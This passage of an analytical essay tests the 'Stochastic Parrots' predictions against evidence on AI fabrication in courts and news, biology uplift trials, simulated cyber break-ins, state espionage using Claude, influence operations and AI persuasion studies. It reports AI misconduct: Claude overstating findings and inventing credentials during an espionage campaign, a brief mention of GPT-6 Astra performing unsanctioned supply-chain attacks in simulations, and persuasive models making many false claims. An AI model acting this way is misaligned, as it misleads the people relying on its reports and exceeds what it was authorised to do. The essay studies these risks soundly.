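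On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, cancelled the later injunction. Its judges wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. They therefore gave the case to a different judge over the appearance of bias as well as the invented material. It is still a more serious case than *Mata*, because a court order binds people as soon as a judge issues it, whereas an opponent has every reason to check a lawyer's brief.

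In a police case in England, the main problem was misplaced trust in who had written a statement, rather than a false fact. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, an officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and asked for a tear-jerking victim personal statement that would secure the highest sentence. These statements are meant to tell the court how a crime has affected someone, and judges consider them when they pass sentence. The officer was counting on readers to take the words for the mother's own, as they would have done. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence but condemned the officer's method.

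### AI answers about the news

The largest test of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They used the free versions, and the sample was 2,709 answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

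The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The 20% is the closest figure to a rate of fabrication, but it also includes answers that were merely outdated. Gemini considerably raised the average for sourcing problems. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

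Crediting false information to a named broadcaster uses the reputation of an organisation that is accountable for what it publishes. The broadcaster may lose trust over a report it never made. But the journalists judged answers and did not observe readers, so the study did not measure how many people believed the errors or acted on them.

The assistants had also improved. On questions about BBC news, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, which matters because the products have changed a great deal since.

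### How often recent models are wrong

Estimates of the error rate range from under 1% to 75%, depending on the questions and on what counts as an error. The high figures come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* used to test models without web access. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the company's o4-mini answered 75% of these questions wrong, compared with 26% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer 52% of the questions, while o4-mini declined only 1%. Its share of right answers fell from 24% to 22%, so when it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right.

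Both of those models are small. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of the questions correctly on a revised version of the test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's own report. At most about 30% of its answers were therefore wrong, even if it attempted every question.

The low figures come from prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports that, on thousands of these prompts, OpenAI found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response makes many claims. OpenAI sells the model and used another AI model to grade the answers. Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.1 Thinking had done slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures.

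Searching documents before answering helps, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a system can find the right page and still misreport it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal tools that retrieve documents still produced false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The news assistants could also search the web, and attribution was still their biggest weakness.

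Models have improved little on some tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install. An invented name is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under it for programmers to install. In five recent models, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names did not exist. The best model in a comparable earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo from 2024, had a rate of 3.59%. The 2026 study did not include that year's strongest models, which may do better, but it shows that newer models don't automatically invent fewer names.

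### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces fabrication to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from an enormous collection of examples which text is likely. A large model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, and the model has little to learn from if the date appears once or never in the training text. It has still learned very well what a birthday looks like. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

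They made the argument precise by comparing two tasks, producing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Suppose we test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved that

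error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model could plausibly make, and δ, which is usually small after the first stage, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated around the threshold. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if a model can't tell right dates from wrong ones and misjudges nearly half of the mixture, almost all the dates it generates will be false. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage.

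Court citations combine both features, because their format is completely regular but which cases exist is largely arbitrary. A model can easily follow the template and fill it with a case that never happened, as Charlotin told AFP in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers judge their models largely by tests that discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does better to guess a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, than to decline. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. Under that scoring, o4-mini gets 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22%. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, they would get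 −51% and −4%.

They propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, the model would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At 90%, it would lose nine points, so guessing would raise its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure. The same logic applies to models with web access, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

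This explanation is convenient for OpenAI because it attributes much of the problem to tests that the whole industry uses, even though a company can already train its models not to guess. The results for gpt-5-thinking-mini suggest that OpenAI did so, but the model declined to answer half the questions. The analysis supports the critics' view that text alone doesn't show which statements are true. But the proof applies to any system fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it predicts one word at a time, and it doesn't depend on whether the system understands anything. The proof also doesn't show that fabrication is inevitable, because a model can learn to decline to answer.

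### Whether better models will end the problem

Bender and colleagues were right about this harm. People trusted fluent text that nobody had checked, and other people were harmed as a result. The critics' low opinion of the models did not make this prediction wrong, because it depended only on the models producing convincing text that was sometimes false.

However, that opinion may have hidden part of the reason users trust models. The 2021 paper mostly attributes this trust to fluency, but a model's previous correct answers also give users a more sensible reason to trust it. "We have this issue because AI is just too good — but not perfect," Charlotin said in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). If correct answers were a matter of chance, as Bender suggested in 2024, users would soon find out and stop relying on them.

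People who expect the problem to pass can point to the falling error rates in news answers and in OpenAI's tests. If the trend continues and models learn to decline, invented citations could become rare. The counterargument is that people rely more on better models and check them less, which can outweigh the improvement. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer who kept relying on Claude after his clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft it had written. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

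The court database can't settle this disagreement. Its growth could come from more people using AI, users checking less, or judges getting better at spotting fakes, and Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings have gone unchallenged. A random sample of each year's filings would be much more useful. Researchers could check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained, and ask the filers whether they had used AI. The problem is passing if invented citations become rarer across all filings, with or without AI. If they become rarer only among AI-assisted filings while the overall share rises, wider use is adding invented citations faster than better models are reducing them.

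To find out whether people check less as models improve, researchers could have some lawyers work with a very accurate assistant and others with a poor one, then give them all the same draft with planted errors. If the lawyers who had used the accurate assistant missed more of the errors, its accuracy would be making them careless. For news, researchers would need to repeat the broadcasters' study and also measure how many people rely on the answers. About 7% of online news consumers used AI assistants for news in 2025. The improvement on BBC questions from 51% to 37% was large, but a 38% rise in the number of answers people rely on would cancel it.

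## Dangerous knowledge and help for attackers

Unlike people misled by an invented court case, some users want help with something harmful. In their remark about "dangerous knowledge", Bender and colleagues assumed that these users would distrust a model's answers and use them only as clues for a web search.

Under that assumption, a model can help an attacker only as much as a slightly better search would. People who study misuse use "uplift" to mean how much a model raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools they have. Bender and colleagues in effect assumed that uplift would be close to zero.

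The other bad actors listed in "Stochastic Parrots" don't care whether a text is true. That fits a propagandist but not someone writing attack code, which has to run.

An unreliable answer can still be useful if the user can check it easily. An attacker can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it, and loses little if it doesn't. A mistake in a laboratory can waste a week and leave no sign of what went wrong. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the evidence on biology and on computer attacks.

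### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks working in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they received only safety training.

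Hong and colleagues gave 77 of the 153 participants, chosen at random, the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The second group could search the internet, as the user in the 2021 paper would do anyway, so the trial comes close to a direct test of that paper's assumption.

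Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results slightly favour the models. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62 times, includes no effect, and this analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because they chose it after seeing the results.

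For the three core tasks together, the estimate was a factor of about 1.3. If the internet group's 6.6% success rate rose by that much, roughly two more people per hundred would succeed. A gain of that size would hardly matter for most crimes, but it might matter a great deal for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

Wrong answers seem to be part of why the models did not help more. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People using them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but did not ask for the right ones more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise bad answers that beginners can't. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single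 model. Participants with models were learning from experience that the answers were unreliable, which Bender and colleagues had assumed such users would know from the start.

People with higher expectations of the models made poor forecasts of this result. Subject-matter experts and practised forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would succeed and 12% of those without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without.

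The trial is still weak evidence that models give no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so their results can't show whether a beginner could manage the whole process. Much stronger models have also come out since. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

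### What Anthropic reports about biology

Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of questions about biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

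This was a precaution. Anthropic's tests no longer ruled out that the model could meaningfully help someone build a weapon, but the company had not found that it could. Anthropic also sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it has commercial reasons both for and against issuing a warning. A warning restricts a product that customers pay for, but it also advertises how capable the product is. Raji and colleagues borrowed the word "criti-hype" for this second concern.

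The threshold is about skilled users, so the trial with beginners can't be used to judge whether a model has crossed it. A virologist can check a model's answers and use only the good ones. If beginners failed partly because they couldn't tell which answers were wrong, experts might gain more from the same model, though they also need less help to begin with.

Anthropic described five cases of scientists whose research with Claude could also support a weapons programme. It withheld their names and did not claim that any of them intended harm. One spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. The filters block such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so this researcher used weaker ones, and the company judged the help from those models to be mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental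 design, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters didn't block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

Anthropic did not treat these cases as signs that a biological attack was imminent. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that trained scientists thought the models worth using. Some went to considerable trouble to reach them from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, which suggests they saw the models as more than a slightly better search engine.

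### Simulated break-ins

Computer attacks are easier to test, and an independent body, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), does much of the testing. It builds imitation company networks and instructs models to break into them. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

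In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covered a harder network. The number of runs on that network comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

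| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

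Small gains in reliability compound over 32 steps, as in the invented ten-step task. If each step succeeded independently, a model would need to get about 96% of steps right to finish three runs in ten, and about 98% to finish six in ten.

The change is also recent. AISI wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. No model could solve AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

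AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The estimates for the strongest models are rough, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

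The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended systems.

Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to solve it, at a cost of $168. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

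This test also has limits, many of them reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake let them start further inside the network than intended. The network had automatic protection but no security team watching it. AISI also tested the models working alone and didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

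Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's security, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. (Attacks that nobody ordered, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers, are a separate danger.)

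AISI underestimated language models in 2026 even though testing them is its job. A year earlier, the experts who forecast the results of the laboratory trial had overestimated them. So people who think language models understand nothing are not the only ones who have underestimated them, and low expectations have sometimes been more accurate than high ones.

### An espionage campaign with invented findings

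In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was backed by the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded.

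Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a system to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude also made things up. It often overstated what it had found, and it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, and Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Fabrication, which has embarrassed many lawyers, may therefore have protected some of the targets. Anthropic did not say how many attempted break-ins failed for this reason.

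But the model's errors protected the targets less than the 2021 paper would lead us to expect. Bender and colleagues were right that a careful misuser would treat a model's answers as unconfirmed. The attackers, however, checked the answers against the systems they were attacking, and the correct ones gave them access to other people's data. A false login only leads to a failed attempt, so an error matters less to an attacker than to a lawyer, who can lose a case over a false citation.

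All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company named no victims and published no technical evidence in the report that outsiders could use to check it. It also used the report to argue that defenders should adopt AI, which it sells. The estimate of 80% to 90% is especially hard to interpret because it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much of the campaign would have been impossible without Claude. The attackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which a well-funded state group could have hired people to run.

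### Known victims

Later cases caused more damage. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic stopped several campaigns with confirmed victims. In one, a group it linked to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to force the company to pay. In a third, attackers used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and stealing data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

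Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people only a year earlier, but it has no comparison group to support this claim about uplift. The company acknowledges that criminals were stealing customer data and demanding payment long before they had language models. It also chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026. Most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

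The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Their score measures how worrying an account's behaviour was, not whether an attack succeeded. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for misuse in general.

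On the little evidence available, attempts to build physical weapons have gone less well. Anthropic described a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed.

### Wrong from the start, or out of date?

One defence of the 2021 sentence is that it was about right when Bender and colleagues wrote it and later went out of date, as most statements about technology do. GPT-3 could not have run an espionage campaign, and even the best models of 2024 struggled with beginners' hacking exercises.

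The wording makes that defence harder to accept. Bender and colleagues wrote that the answers were "synthetic and therefore not credible", which makes credibility depend on where a text came from. If they had written "often wrong and therefore not credible", they would have been describing the models of their day. Training can't change a text's origin, so their premise also covers every later model, including the ones that broke into Zero Energy. It was also an odd premise for a paper about what would happen as models kept growing, because a reader who accepted it would have had no reason to check whether the answers were getting better.

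As a general principle, then, the premise was false from the start. People judge a source by how often it has been right and by whether they can check it, and they can apply both tests to synthetic text. But the sentence is a passing remark about tax advice, and it may only describe what users in 2021 would have thought of GPT-3. It shows that the critics weren't thinking about competent help for attackers, not that they had considered the possibility and ruled it out.

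The argument that the premise led the critics to miss a major harm is convincing for computer attacks. Models now do most of the work in campaigns with real victims, and the 2021 list includes nothing like this. The argument is much weaker for biology, where the one large trial found that models gave no clear advantage over an internet search. That is roughly what one would expect from the 2021 sentence, although a repeat of the trial with 2026 models could easily have a different result.

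Attackers seem to have done much less harm so far than the tests suggest. The 2025 campaign breached only a handful of about 30 targets, most of the banned users were still preparing their attacks, and none of the cyber cases that Anthropic described in 2026 involved its strongest models. But this gap doesn't support the premise, because most of it seems to have other causes. Mathur reports that AISI named safeguards, monitoring and the defenders' own security teams as the barriers between its test results and real attacks. The models' answers are good enough to help an attacker who gets past these barriers.

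Nobody can measure the gap well, either. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service and reports only the misuse it catches. Its filters may also push people to other services. The company found that one platform serving virologists was sending requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

In biology, models' wrong answers seem to account for part of the gap between the models' test scores and what people achieve using them. That part could shrink as models improve, even if safeguards stay the same.

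## Persuasion and extremist recruitment

Bender and colleagues warned that extremists could recruit people by filling their message boards with machine-written posts from fake sympathisers. The critics expected the worst harm to be violence by the new recruits against other people.

*Stochastic Parrots* took its evidence on extremist recruitment from McGuffie and Newhouse's *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020). Their terrorism research centre had already tested GPT-2. That model needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training on mass shooters' manifestos to produce extremist text, and afterwards everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt.

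McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal of satanic elites. When they asked whether the anonymous figure behind it was a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence of this. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the same question, it answered yes. GPT-3 also wrote new discussions in the style of Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that closed in 2017. In one, a user seeks recruits for a terrorist group and another immediately asks to join. All the published examples came from the first or second attempt at a prompt.

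McGuffie and Newhouse considered GPT-3 more capable than Bender and her co-authors did. They credited it with deep knowledge of extremist communities and worried about a system that could answer a curious person's questions in detail, as a believer in a conspiracy theory would. "Stochastic Parrots" mentions the conspiracy-theorist persona only as a source of posts for message boards. Bender and her co-authors had read about the more interactive danger but repeated only the part that required less of the model.

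### Fake crowds with small audiences

Much of the public evidence on fake crowds comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert campaigns and publishes reports on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam networks.

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes close to the prediction. A network of users, most of them writing in Russian, promoted Konstantin Rudnev, the founder of an alleged cult, who was facing a court case in Argentina. They generated articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and comments on those articles for other accounts to post. Their instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account. Some users also drafted invitations to women's groups. Outside reporting had linked the themes of these invitations to recruitment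 for the alleged cult, but OpenAI couldn't confirm what the invitations were for.

The network's Facebook pages usually had a few hundred followers, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. The network had more success with editors, since regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. A separate operation, probably Russian, had similar results in Africa. Its social media pages attracted little attention, but news sites ran dozens of articles under the name of a Norwegian-trained academic who doesn't seem to exist.

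In another case from the same report, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts for X from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Six posts are a small sample, but they suggest that the size of an account's existing audience mattered much more than the text.

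Later reports describe similar results. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese networks, one of which posed as ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake research institute that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. Its posts got few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute's website looked respectable largely because its creators had copied real scholarship. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, so the most convincing part of the deception didn't require a language model.

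Bender and colleagues had called machine-written posts a "cheap way to boost recruitment", which suggests they saw the cost of writing as the main obstacle. For these campaigns, the main obstacle was getting anyone to read what they wrote. If this was a mistake, it was a misjudgment of audiences rather than of the models' competence.

A flood of posts can also do harm without persuading anybody. A ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement described a programme that used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts to silence critics. Its methods included mass posting, false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, and forged documents. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these descriptions.

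The low engagement figures are less reassuring about extremist message boards, because someone who reads a forum silently and feels less alone leaves no trace in a count of likes. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, and the Chinese programme mostly ran other models on its own computers. McGuffie and Newhouse warned in 2020 about copies of GPT-3 without safeguards, and an extremist group can now download a model that no company can switch off. OpenAI has a stake in its reports too, since they advertise its safeguards and the one about data centres concerned criticism of its own industry.

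These figures are even less useful for judging effects on elections. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) acknowledged the risk of covert campaigns in a year when much of the world was voting. The Rybar user later asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and the most ambitious of the network's projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out such plans on the ground. Even an accurate count of views can't show how many votes a campaign changed, if any. To find that out, researchers have to measure people's opinions before and after they read the text.

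### Conversations that change opinions

A chatbot can also argue with people one at a time, which the 2021 paper did not discuss. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gave reasons to expect AI to be good at this: it doesn't tire, it costs less than a person, and it can draft many replies and send only the most persuasive one.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended up 10 points higher than in the control group,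 not that 10% of people changed sides.

The strongest standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved participants by almost 12 points. Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 41% more than the message did. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also built the reply-picking system that *Artificial Influence* had described. They used data from more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, and had it choose the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group banned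 by a large company could still use one.

In this study, giving models information about the participant added less than half a point on average, though many people had expected AI to persuade by exploiting personal details. Facts mattered much more, and instructing a model to provide information worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the wider research on personalization as conflicting, since an earlier study had found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The 2026 paper also reports that facts and evidence were what persuaded voters in experiments by Lin and co-workers in the United States, Canada and Poland.

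### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI models. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. Some talked to a person and some to an AI model, and the researchers didn't tell them which.

The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

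| Persuader | Average effect on agreement (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

No individual debater, canvasser or other human persuader was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI supported it afterward, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

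Speed gave the AI a large advantage. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Language models are very good at changing minds. Someone who accepted the claim in "Stochastic Parrots" that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind might have expected them to be poor at it. But most of the models' lead over experts seems to come from supplying many facts quickly, and personal information about the reader adds little. The critics could therefore have kept their view of understanding and still predicted this danger, if they had asked what happens when a machine can produce facts faster than anyone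 can answer them.

The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

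However, the effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants had a new chance to donate, their donations showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

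### Persuasive and false

In the 2025 experiments, models also tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts made it more persuasive and reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model for most of the checking, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers.

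When the researchers sought the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the model made more claims and a larger share of them were false. The average condition produced 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them false, or about one false claim. The most persuasive conditions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them false, or between six and seven false claims.

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims, whether true or false, and accuracy fell as a side effect. A model that has to produce more than 20 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

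The 2026 experiments support this explanation. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In these experiments, the replies that were wrong more often also changed more minds, because participants gave false claims about as much weight as true ones. This suggests that a model can be both unreliable and dangerously persuasive, although people who criticise the Parrots paper sometimes treat warnings about these two problems as incompatible. The result fits the paper's account of how people read fluent text. It also resembles the problem of lawyers who trusted invented cases, except that a persuader can gain from the reader's trust.

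Persuasion and falsehood tend to go together, but developers can probably weaken the link. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. In 2025, GPT-4.5 made false claims more than 30% of the time, about 13 percentage points more than GPT-3.5, which came out over two years earlier. A critic who expected better models to make fewer false claims when arguing a case would have been too optimistic.

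### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

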